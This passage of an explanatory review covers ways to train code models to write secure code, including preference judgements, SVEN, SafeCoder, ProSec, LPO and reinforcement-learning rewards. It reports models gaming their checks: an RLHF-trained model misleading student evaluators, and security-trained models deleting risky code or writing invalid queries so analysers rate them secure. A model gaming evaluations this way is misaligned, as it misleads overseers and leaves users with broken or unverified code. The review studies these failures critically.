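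After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the patches and a language model the other. Participants changed their minds 17 per cent of the time when told that a model had written the patch they had chosen, and 6 per cent when told that a person had. This difference came from the students, while the professionals switched equally rarely in both cases. Not telling raters where a program came from would avoid this bias.

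### Training against a human judge

The people discussed so far judged fixed programs. RLHF keeps updating the code model to get higher ratings from the judge, and those ratings may improve even if the model gets no better at the task.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on programming problems. In a pilot study, student evaluators checked programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as an easily computed stand-in for human approval. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

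After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share of correct ones had barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 29.6 per cent of the earlier programs and 47.9 per cent of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. The later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test.

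Wen and colleagues measured correctness rather than security but, like the test that looks up alice, the two simple tests check only ordinary inputs. Rewarding a model for passing such tests does not train it to handle the unusual inputs that attackers use.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how much the experiment proves. They went through the code and found serious problems, especially in a companion experiment on questions about long stories. The stories used in training had been cut so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. When they trained a newer base model with the full text, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

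In the programming experiment, they found that the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. The limit could by itself push a model towards dense, unreadable code. However, they did not rerun the experiment with these faults fixed or repeat either human study. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

The size of the effect is therefore unreliable, and the readability finding is especially unreliable. It is better supported that the quality of the check mattered more than training itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests, correctness improved and its wrong programs misled the students far less often. A check that misses most vulnerabilities is therefore a poor basis for training.

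### Getting better judgements

**Security specialists.** Liu and colleagues attribute the ties to a lack of specialist knowledge, but they did not test any specialists. A specialist would surely recognise `os.popen`, but the two experts in the study by Lunghi and colleagues disagreed about a third of the programs. Paying specialists to label tens of thousands of pairs would also be too expensive, so it makes more sense to have them check samples and write the instructions for everyone else.

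People find more vulnerabilities when someone explicitly tells them to look. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which several developers missed a well-known, easy-to-spot vulnerability, and many of them found it after learning that the code contained one. For *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code with two vulnerabilities. Those whose instructions mentioned security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in that code.

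Asking developers to choose the more secure program takes almost no effort, so any company that collects feedback on code should do it. But CodePrefBench shows the limits of this instruction. The developers who compared programs for it could answer that two were equally secure, so they were evidently already judging security, yet they saw no difference in three quarters of the pairs. Raters told only to "choose the better answer" would presumably do worse.

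Models also need the criterion in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues removed it, one CodeFavor model's accuracy on security fell from 95 to 83 per cent, and another's from 92 to 74 per cent. A general criterion worked almost as well as a specific one.

If a rater only records a preference for program A, the reward model gets no information about whether A was safer, shorter or the only one that ran. Iannone and colleagues avoided this by asking separately whether a patch preserved the functionality, regardless of security, and whether it removed the vulnerability, regardless of functionality. With two such scores, a trainer can reserve the full reward for programs that do well on both, which excludes working programs with a vulnerability and secure but useless ones, such as a lookup function that always returns an empty list.

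Separate scores also let the trainer decide how much security counts. Multiplying the security reward by 4.4 would widen its gap from 0.39 to about 1.73, the gap for correctness. But this would magnify the mistakes equally, and a pair in which nobody saw the vulnerability would still carry no information.

Security may not need comparisons at all. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) class it with correctness as something that has an objectively verifiable best answer, unlike speed, where a better program may always exist. They argue that when there is such an answer, fine-tuning on the good programs is enough, and preference training may even do harm. That seems right for parameterised queries, but it's less convincing for access control, where people first have to agree on what the secure answer is.

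Language models and people make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both to review code. In one pair of programs compared for correctness, all three developers missed that the request concerned only lower-case letters, which every model identified. In another, the developers chose correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 wrongly reported faults in the correct program. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which Liu and colleagues cite as closely related work, points out bugs so that the people who provide RLHF feedback can judge code more precisely.

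AI reviewers are also biased. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models about coding style, first in words and then with pairs of programs. One model, Qwen3-8B, never chose the same option after the researchers swapped the order, though it had seemed highly consistent. Trainers can catch this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time, and keeping only the verdicts that agree. Removing comments from the code may also help. The CodeFavor models were worse at recognising correct code when they could see the comments, though their security verdicts hardly changed.

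A model can probably help most by making a specific claim that the developer can check, such as "this call passes the visitor's text to a shell". A developer who would have called the two programs a tie can then look at the line or try an attack. If the developer accepts the claim without checking it, the label only repeats the model's opinion but still costs as much as a human judgement. If that opinion comes from recognising the patterns that analysers flag, a reward model trained on the labels will miss the same vulnerabilities the analysers miss.

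## Training on pairs of vulnerable and secure code

When a programmer has fixed a vulnerability in a program, we know that the fixed version is more secure than the original. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't depend on judgments like those of the developers in CodePrefBench, who usually saw no difference. Comparing the two versions also identifies the few tokens that changed, so training can concentrate on them. Researchers have built several systems on this idea since 2023, and they report large gains in security with little or no loss of general ability. The earlier systems did much worse when other researchers tested the same programs for both security and function.

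### SVEN: a secure prefix and a vulnerable one

He and Vechev (2023) describe SVEN, the earliest of these systems, in *Large Language Models for Code*. To get clean training pairs, they checked three existing collections of GitHub commits by hand, because many of the supposed security fixes did not fix a security problem. One collection listed a commit as a fix for path traversal because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a directory name. They kept 803 pairs covering nine types of weakness, including 204 for SQL injection, the largest group. When they trained on about 19 times as many unchecked pairs, both security and functional correctness were worse.

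SVEN learns two prefixes without changing the code model's weights. Each prefix is a short sequence of numbers added to the model's internal state before it reads the prompt. One steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. Together they add about 0.1 per cent to the number of parameters.

To train the prefixes, SVEN compares the two versions of each program and marks the tokens that differ. The loss has three parts:

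- On changed tokens, −log *P*, where *P* is the probability of the token with the matching prefix. The secure prefix learns to produce the fix, and the vulnerable prefix learns to produce the flaw.
- On changed tokens, −log [*P* / (*P* + *P*′)], where *P*′ is the probability of the same token with the opposite prefix. This pushes the two prefixes apart.
- On unchanged tokens, the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the original model. This is meant to keep the rest of the program as it was.

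If the question mark in the parameterised user lookup has probability 0.8 with the secure prefix and 0.1 with the vulnerable one, the second part of the loss is −ln(0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 0.12. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01 give the same result, although the secure prefix would then hardly ever produce a placeholder. Because this part of the loss only compares the two probabilities, it doesn't prevent both from becoming very small. This is why He and Vechev kept the first part, which raises the probability of the fix itself.

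With the secure prefix, 92.3 per cent of the programs generated by CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, were secure, up from 59.1 per cent. With the vulnerable prefix, the share fell to 36.8 per cent. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that would not compile, then used CodeQL to check the rest for security. They measured functional correctness on a separate set of tasks, HumanEval, and the scores stayed close to the original model's.

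### SafeCoder: 465 pairs from 145 million commits

Checking pairs by hand is slow, so the same research group automated the collection for its next system, SafeCoder. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) searched public GitHub projects for small commits that looked like security fixes, then ran CodeQL on each project before and after the commit. They kept a commit only if it removed every warning of a given type.

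| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Commits searched | more than 145 million |
| Small commits that looked like security fixes | 150,000 |
| Cases that CodeQL could analyse | 25,000 |
| Fixes that CodeQL confirmed | 1,211 |
| Examples after balancing and cleaning | 465 |

For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a request that described what the code does without mentioning security. The researchers added SVEN's 803 pairs, for a total of 1,268 examples, and mixed these with a much larger set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model therefore learned to follow instructions and to write secure code in the same training run.

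For ordinary examples, SafeCoder uses the standard loss. For a security pair, it uses

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*s*) − Σ log(1 − *P*(*v*)),

where *s* runs over the changed tokens in the secure version and *v* over those in the vulnerable version. The first sum is small when the model gives the tokens of the fix a high probability. The second, called the unlikelihood loss, is small when it gives the flawed tokens a low one.

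In the user lookup, the two versions first differ after `WHERE name = `. Suppose the model gives the next token in the secure version, a question mark, a probability of 0.2, and the next token in the pasted version, a quotation mark, 0.6. These two tokens add −ln 0.2 − ln(1 − 0.6) ≈ 2.53 to the loss. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the tokens add 0.16. The words `SELECT * FROM users` add nothing because they are the same in both versions.

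The penalty also covers later tokens in the vulnerable version, such as `+ name`. By that point the model has opened the quotation mark, so making `+ name` less likely does not restore the placeholder and could instead lead to a broken query.

He and colleagues tried SafeCoder on six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. About 90 per cent of the resulting programs were secure, which they describe as a gain of about 30 per cent, meaning percentage points. Compared with the same models after ordinary instruction tuning, which is the fairer baseline, the gain ranged from 21 to 30 points and averaged 26. HumanEval scores fell for all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. These drops are small, but they make the paper's phrase "security-for-free" a slight overstatement.

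They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the share of secure programs:

| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| SafeCoder without the penalty on flawed tokens | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| SafeCoder with the loss on all tokens, changed or not | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| SafeCoder with only SVEN's pairs | 74.1% | 69.2% |

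Without negative examples, security fell by 5 points in one model and 12 in the other. For these models, showing the flaw, marked as wrong, alongside the fix worked better than showing only the fix. This is evidence against deleting every vulnerable example from a fine-tuning set if matching fixes are available.

The last row shows how much the result depends on which weaknesses the training data covers. He and colleagues wrote test scenarios for every combination of language and weakness in their data, but SVEN's pairs cover only nine weaknesses. On scenarios with weaknesses also missing from SafeCoder's data, three of four models gained almost nothing or got slightly worse, while Mistral-7B improved from 57.7 to 67.4 per cent. Most of the models had apparently learned particular repairs rather than how to write secure code in general.

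### ProSec: provoking mistakes and repairing them

A method that teaches particular repairs needs many pairs. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that public code can't supply them, because programmers avoid most insecure practices before they commit code. SafeCoder's figures suggest that pairs are also scarce because most candidates can't be analysed. CodeQL could analyse only about one in six, and the rest usually failed because a library was missing.

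ProSec makes its own pairs, in three steps:

1. A general language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, receives a weakness and a programming language and thinks of situations where the weakness could occur. It combines these with ordinary coding requests. A request to search a list of names could become a request for a website's user search, for example.
2. The code model that is to be trained answers each new request several times. A static analyser picks out the answers with a weakness.
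3. The same code model receives its flawed answer back, with the weakness named, and rewrites it. The analyser keeps the rewrites that raise no warning.

Each ProSec training pair consists of a flawed answer and a repaired one, both written by the model being trained. Because ProSec gives the model a description of what is wrong, it can obtain secure answers that the model almost never writes without that help. Xu and colleagues found that models could often repair code they had got wrong on the first attempt.

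The invented requests led to 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary requests. Only about 0.7 per cent of ordinary requests led to code that set off the analyser. The invented requests cost only about $5 for each weakness. Claude's requests tended to be repetitive, so the researchers generated 10,000 per weakness and kept the 2,000 most varied.

Training only on these pairs would teach a model to add security measures everywhere. A function that cleans up text for a web page, for instance, can garble the output of a command-line program. ProSec therefore adds normal pairs, in which the request is ordinary and the ordinary answer is marked as better than the security repair.

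Xu and colleagues varied how many of the normal pairs they used:

| Share of normal pairs used | Programs with a vulnerability | Score on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| 70% | 25.6% | 45.1% |

The model in the top row has by far the best security score, but it has lost most of its ability to program. Xu and colleagues noticed this loss because they measured programming ability as well as security.

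### The preference loss, worked through

The usual way to train on preference pairs without a reward model is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. As the previous section explained, RLHF with a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(gap/β). DPO works backwards, from the change in the odds to the gap in reward:

gap = β [log(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*))].

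Here *w* is the preferred answer and *l* the other one, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this gap into the probability that someone would prefer *w*. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

*L* = −log σ(gap), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

Suppose the original model answers the user lookup request with the parameterised function 20 per cent of the time and the pasted one 60 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the loss works out like this:

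| | Parameterised | Pasted | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.693 |
| After training, good outcome | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.616 |
| After training, bad outcome | 10% | 6% | 84% | 0.616 |

In both outcomes, the odds of the parameterised version rise fivefold, from 1:3 to 5:3, so the gap is 0.1 × ln 5 ≈ 0.16 and the loss is the same. But in the bad outcome, the model writes the parameterised function half as often as before. "Anything else" could include good solutions in a different style, but it could also include a function with no query in it. The second part of SVEN's loss has the same weakness, and DPO has no separate term to raise the probability of the fix.

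ProSec's default is a variant called SimPO:

*L* = −log σ((β / |*w*|) log π(*w*) − (β / |*l*|) log π(*l*) − γ).

SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the answer in tokens, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The margin γ requires the preferred answer to score clearly higher than the rejected one. The formula leaves out the original model, which saves memory but removes the reference point. In the lookup example, SimPO also gives the bad outcome the same score as the good one if both functions have the same length. ProSec relies on its normal pairs to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

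### How much ProSec gained

Xu and colleagues report that models trained on ProSec's data were 25.2 to 35.4 per cent more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's. These are relative reductions in vulnerable code:

| Model | Original | Trained on SafeCoder's data | Trained on ProSec's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% vulnerable | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% vulnerable | 40.3% | 26.0% |

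ProSec's advantage over SafeCoder's data is 11 to 14 percentage points. Compared with the original models, ProSec cut vulnerable code by a third for one model and by half for the other. Scores on two sets of ordinary coding tasks rose by 2 to 5 points.

ProSec's advantage comes partly from its larger dataset, which is about seven times the size of SafeCoder's. In a smaller test, 33.1 per cent of programs were vulnerable after training on SafeCoder's data, 28.9 per cent after training on an equally large sample of ProSec's, and 25.0 per cent after training on all of ProSec's. About half of the difference remains when the two sets are the same size.

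The way ProSec was graded is a bigger concern. Xu and colleagues treat a static analyser as an "oracle" when they choose the pairs, then test the models on Meta's CyberSecEval with a related analyser. The result therefore has the same weakness as the filtering experiment by Improta and colleagues. The coding scores also come from other tasks, so they don't show how many of the newly "secure" programs work.

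A developer could also leave the model unchanged and run the analyser every time it writes code. In the same smaller test, the original Phi-3-mini did about as well as ProSec when it had up to five chances to correct flagged code, with 26.3 per cent of its code vulnerable. With ten chances it did better, at 19.4 per cent. ProSec is faster because it needs no analyser after training.

### Localized preference optimization

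Unlike SVEN and SafeCoder, ProSec applies its loss to every token in both answers. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces localized preference optimization (LPO), which combines preference training with the older idea of applying the loss only to the changes.

Each of the 9,987 examples in the final dataset, DiSCo, contains a request, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of the difference, all written by GPT-4o. To make the examples varied, the prompts drew on 534 known security issues and 75 Python libraries. Analysers initially found security issues in 37.4 per cent of the "secure" programs. One round of corrections reduced this to 12.7 per cent. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4 per cent but made the code overcomplicated, and models trained on that code did slightly worse.

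Training has two stages. The model first learns to write the explanation followed by the secure program, through ordinary fine-tuning. LPO then uses the loss

*L* = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ log π(*u*),

where Δ is SimPO's difference between the two answers, calculated from the changed tokens only. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the tokens *u* of the secure answer that did not change. Its weight, α, is 0.05.

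Saqib and colleagues argue that spreading the loss over every token weakens the effect of the few that matter. SimPO's formula suggests a more specific problem. Code before the first change has the same probability in both versions, so it cancels out if they are equally long. But secure code is often longer, because it contains an extra check. SimPO divides each version's log-probability by its length, so making the shared code less likely lowers the vulnerable version's score more than the secure version's. The model can therefore reduce its loss by making that code less likely. LPO leaves the shared code out of the comparison.

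These are the results for StarCoder2-7B:

| Training | Programs with a security warning | Coding tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SafeCoder | 49.8% | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuning on DiSCo | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| The same, without the loss on unchanged tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |

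SafeCoder looks far weaker here than in its own tests, where about 90 per cent of programs were secure. Saqib and colleagues used different tasks and counted any warning from CodeQL or Bandit, whereas SafeCoder's tests checked each scenario for one weakness.

The bottom row repeats the pattern from ProSec's normal pairs. Without the loss on unchanged tokens, the model's code had the fewest warnings, but the model lost more than a quarter of its coding ability. Saqib and colleagues explain that such models satisfy the training objective by writing incoherent code, which an analyser may accept as secure. This is unsurprising given LPO's settings. With a β of 10 and a γ of 5.4, two 30-token versions of a function reach the margin only when the model makes the secure one about ten million times as likely as the other, and training pushes strongly to widen the gap until then.

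Even the complete method lowered coding performance for some models. Mistral-7B solved 37.1 per cent of the coding tasks after fine-tuning on DiSCo and 28.7 per cent after LPO.

It's odd that DPO and SimPO made no difference, given that ProSec got large reductions from plain SimPO. Perhaps the settings were wrong for the two methods, or GPT-4o's pairs are less useful here than a model's own mistakes. Either way, the table does not establish that preference training for security has to be localized.

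One clear advantage of DiSCo over SafeCoder's data is that training on it can reduce even weaknesses it has no examples of. When Saqib and colleagues removed every example of the weaknesses in two test sets and retrained StarCoder2, warnings on one of these sets still fell from 56.3 to 16.6 per cent. They suggest that examples of related weaknesses made up for the missing ones, since the data covers 431 CWE categories. However, SafeCoder eliminated SQL injection from StarCoder2's answers, and LPO did not.

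The security results have a familiar flaw, because Saqib and colleagues graded the models with CodeQL and Bandit, the same tools they had used to correct the training data. Their list of issues also came partly from the two tools' manuals.

### When missing code counts as secure

A user lookup that always returns an empty list would pass any test that looks only for vulnerabilities.

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, found similar behaviour with SVEN. They wrote functional tests for 91 security-sensitive tasks and ran them on the same programs they checked with CodeQL and SonarQube's analyser. In one task, taken from the Copilot study, the program had to remove an email address from a database. With SVEN, the model produced `SELECT?`, which is safe from injection only because it isn't a valid query. On that task, the functional-and-secure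 rate was 74 percentage points lower with SVEN than without it.

Over all 91 tasks, SVEN came out slightly ahead:

| | CodeGen | CodeGen with SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, by SVEN's own measure | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Working | 49.9% | 43.0% |
| Working and secure | 26.1% | 29.1% |

The gain shrinks from 18 points to 3. Broken code explains only part of the difference, because SVEN's measure also removes duplicates. A model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once scores 50 per cent on that measure. But among programs that worked, SVEN raised the secure share from 41 to 52 per cent, so the prefix taught the model something about security while making it worse at writing code that works.

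Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran a larger test and got worse results. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't train on pairs to several models, using 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark with functional tests, and 1,201 from a security benchmark. They counted a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyser, Bearer, all found no vulnerabilities in it.

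On BigCodeBench, SVEN and SafeCoder lowered the share of programs that were both functional and secure, compared with the original models. This measure strictly requires programs to pass every test, so Dai and colleagues also tried a score that gives partial credit for passing some of the tests. SVEN and SafeCoder still did worse than the original models.

The researchers then followed individual tasks. The table shows what happened to the programs that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had written correctly before the security training:

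| | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs that became "secure" but stopped working | 69 (47%) | 20 (14%) |
| Of these, programs that had simply lost the vulnerable code | 52 | 12 |
| Of these, programs whose vulnerability the analysers missed | 2 | 5 |
| Secure programs that stopped working | 59% | 28% |

In most of the programs in the top row, the model had left out the lines that performed the risky operations. Judged by the security score alone, every program in that row would count as a repair. PromSec, another method, revises a prompt until an analyser reports no more problems, and it left out such lines in 58 of 63 cases. In an example from CodeGuard+, the decoding method that Fu and colleagues propose, only the imports and the first line of the function remained.

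The results in the bottom row are just as bad. Many of these programs broke even though they had no detected vulnerability to remove, so the models had become worse at programming in general, as well as trading features for security. An unfinished program also contains less for an analyser to flag.

In its original evaluation, SafeCoder showed almost no loss on HumanEval, but on BigCodeBench it broke 21 per cent of the secure, working programs by Qwen2.5-Coder and 73 per cent of those by CodeLlama. Some of this damage could come from applying methods to models and prompts they were not tuned for. A faulty installation is less likely, because Dai and colleagues reproduced the original security results on the original tasks. HumanEval's short puzzles may also be too easy to reveal the harm, since BigCodeBench's tasks involve handling files, running commands and using many libraries.

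The security benchmark is weaker evidence. A language model wrote its functional tests, and even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 9 per cent of the tasks, which makes it hard to compare methods. The analysers can also miss vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of SVEN's programs by hand and found 21 with a vulnerability, only 2 of which CodeQL had flagged. The original claims for both SVEN and SafeCoder relied on CodeQL.

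A further audit, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), supports the criticism of CodeQL but provides less evidence about the training. It gave SVEN and SafeCoder 67 Python tasks with tests for both function and security. CodeQL rated about two thirds of the requested programs secure, but only 5.8 per cent of SVEN's and 3.0 per cent of SafeCoder's passed the tests. Tessa and colleagues conclude that the security methods damage functionality. However, they give no results on these tasks for the models without security training, and small models from 2022 and 2023 might have failed most of them anyway. Their figures are also inconsistent, because a stricter rule that requires the analysers and the tests to agree gives higher rates, of 7.0 and 10.2 per cent.

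Their experiments with the wording of prompts are more informative. When they rephrased the comments in the code as a beginner's questions, SVEN's security rate fell by 9 points and SafeCoder's by about 3. Changing comments such as "validate inputs" to "disable input validation" lowered SVEN's rate by 13 points and SafeCoder's by 8. A model that follows a comment telling it to disable validation is arguably doing what the user asked, but a beginner's phrasing shouldn't make code less secure.

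Other researchers have accepted the main criticism, that measuring security on its own can greatly overstate what a defence achieves. *CoGate* (2026), which proposes a different way to steer models towards secure code, repeats this finding.

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Tessa and colleagues tested ProSec or LPO, so their results don't refute the claims for those methods. Both methods have safeguards against broken code that seem to work on ordinary coding tasks. But SafeCoder also kept its HumanEval scores and then did badly on BigCodeBench, so good results on separate coding tasks are not enough, and ProSec and LPO need the same test, with security and function measured on the same programs. The next section covers SecCoderX, a reinforcement learning system that SecCoderX's developers compare with methods of this kind.

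## Rewarding secure code during reinforcement learning

SafeCoder, ProSec and LPO train models on pairs that their developers collected beforehand. If a model starts leaving out risky lines during that training, nothing in the data corrects it. In online reinforcement learning, the model instead gets feedback on answers it writes during training, from an automated score rather than a human judge. The score can combine several checks, such as whether a program works and whether it has a vulnerability.

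Automation makes it possible to score as many programs as reinforcement learning requires. SecCoderX, a system from February 2026, scores up to 1.2 million programs in one training run. The developers in CodePrefBench took 7.8 minutes to compare each pair of programs, and at that pace one person would need about 78,000 hours to compare 1.2 million programs in pairs.

### How GRPO compares answers to one request

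A score is useful only in relation to how well the model usually does on that request. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model, typically about as large as the code model, to predict the usual score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, instead uses the average score of several answers to the same request:

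1. The model writes a group of answers to one request.
2. The reward gives each answer a score, *r*.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, *A* = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if *A* is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

For each token, the model maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*) − β KL,

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip limits ρ to a narrow range, so that one batch of answers can't change the model too much. If ε is 0.2, a token from a good answer gets no further push from that batch once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the one from before this training.

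GRPO often uses many answers per request because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question, and SecCoderX used 10.

Suppose a model writes four versions of the user lookup, and the only test asks for alice:

| Answer | Score for the test alone | Advantage | Score for the test and an attack | Advantage |
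|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Pasted | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Pasted, with other variable names | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Always returns an empty list | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

When the score depends only on the test, each answer that pastes in the name gets the same reinforcement as the parameterised one. Two of the four answers paste in the name, so pasting gets twice as much reinforcement in total. Adding an attack to the score leaves only the parameterised answer with a positive advantage.

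### REAL: tests and an analyser together

In one experiment, rewarding a model only for passing tests made its code much less secure. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, introduced REAL, which uses PPO and combines unit tests with their own static analyser. The analyser traces user input through a program and raises an alert if the input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database call, without passing through a safeguard.

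REAL's reward is

*R* = α*q* + (1 − α)*t*,

where *q* is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and *t* is the share of tests passed. A program that doesn't run gets −1. With equal weights, the parameterised lookup earns 1. The pasted lookup and the one that always returns an empty list each earn 0.5, assuming the second fails every test. The average therefore treats a useful but vulnerable program and a safe but useless one as equals, though both score less than the correct answer.

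Yao and colleagues tried each part of the reward separately. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on SafeSQL, their set of 85 database tasks:

| Reward during training | Passes the tests | No alert | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

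When rewarded only for passing tests, the model passed more of them but almost stopped writing queries that the analyser accepted. The paper doesn't explain why, but pasting values into the query text may be an easier way to get a complicated query working, because a parameterised query also needs the right values in the right order. On a broader set of tasks covering 17 CWEs, the share of solutions without an alert fell only from 39 to 35 per cent, so such a large drop may be specific to database code.

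The 100 per cent figures need caution because the same analyser supplied both the reward and the grade. It also tends to raise too many alerts, so some of the flagged programs may be harmless. The gain in passed tests doesn't depend on the analyser, though, and it shows that a model can learn to write code that passes both the tests and the analyser's security checks.

Yao and colleagues also replaced the analyser's score with security tests. On the broader set, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model passed fewer functional tests than REAL (63 per cent compared with 76). Fewer of its programs also satisfied the analyser, unsurprisingly, since only REAL had trained against it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) later compared REAL's analyser with other rewards on separate tests, and the results were less favourable to the analyser.

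### SecCoderX: a reward without tests

REAL needs functional tests for every training task. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) wanted tens of thousands of tasks in five programming languages and judged that writing tests for them would cost too much. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes their system, SecCoderX, which uses a reward model to score security and checks whether each answer still works by comparing it with the model's earlier answer.

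The tasks are based on real vulnerable code. For each example, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests several projects that might contain similar code. It then writes a request that fits one of these projects and is likely to lead to the same weakness, in a randomly chosen language. This produces about 24,000 requests covering 24 CWEs.

The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It was first trained on 37,000 labelled examples, with explanations by GPT-4.1, to describe what a program does, list its possible weaknesses and check each one. It was then trained with GRPO to give correct verdicts. When it scores an answer, it also receives the CWE that the request is meant to provoke, so it only has to check for that kind of weakness.

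Across four benchmarks, the reward model had an average precision of 59 per cent and an average recall of 81 per cent. GPT-4.1 had the same precision but a recall of 76 per cent. A precision of 59 per cent is not high, although Wu and colleagues call the reward model's signal reliable. If half of the benchmark programs are vulnerable, as in a set of flawed programs and their repaired versions, the reward model flags 41 of every 50 vulnerable programs and 28 of every 50 secure ones, so it classifies about 63 per cent of all the programs correctly.

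### Scoring a flawed program, a patch and an empty answer

For each request, SecCoderX first records the answer that the model gives before this training. It then scores each new answer with these terms:

- **Security, *v*:** 2 if the reward model considers the program secure, and 0 otherwise.
- **Length, *ℓ*:** 1 if the program is at most 30 per cent shorter or 50 per cent longer than the earlier answer, −0.5 if it is between 30 and 50 per cent shorter, and −2 if the change is larger.
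- **Similarity, *s*:** a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the earlier answer's structure remains. It compares syntax trees, which represent how statements and expressions fit together, and ignores the names of variables and functions.
- **Format, *f*:** 1 if the answer presents the code in a marked block, and 0 otherwise.

The total is

*R* = *f* + *v* + *ℓ* + *vℓ*(1 + *s*).

Since the formula multiplies similarity by *v*, similarity counts only when the reward model considers the program secure. The table assumes correct formatting and a similarity of 0.8 for the patches:

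| Answer | Reward model's verdict | *v* | *ℓ* | *s* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed program, unchanged | Vulnerable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flawed program, patched | Secure | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Empty program | Secure | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Flawed program, unchanged | Secure, by mistake | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Flawed program with a long patch | Secure | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | −6.2 |

In the top three rows, the reward works as its designers intended. Patched code scores higher than the original flawed code, and deleting the program scores lower than either. Models in both PurpCode and REAL produced empty answers, a problem the length term addresses directly.

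The other rows show two weaknesses. If the reward model misses an unchanged flaw, the code scores 8, more than a genuine patch. A good patch can also score less than an empty program if it adds too many lines. In a six-line function, four extra lines of input checks are an increase of 67 per cent, so *ℓ* is −2. The formula then multiplies this penalty by the security score, so a long secure answer scores lower than an equally long insecure one.

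The reward model's mistakes also weaken the incentive to patch. With the error rates estimated above, an unchanged flaw receives an average of about 3.1 points and a short patch about 4.5, so the patch's advantage shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.4. Training can still work, because random mistakes tend to average out over many answers. But if the reward model consistently misses the same kind of flaw, GRPO will make that flaw more common.

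### What the missing tests cost

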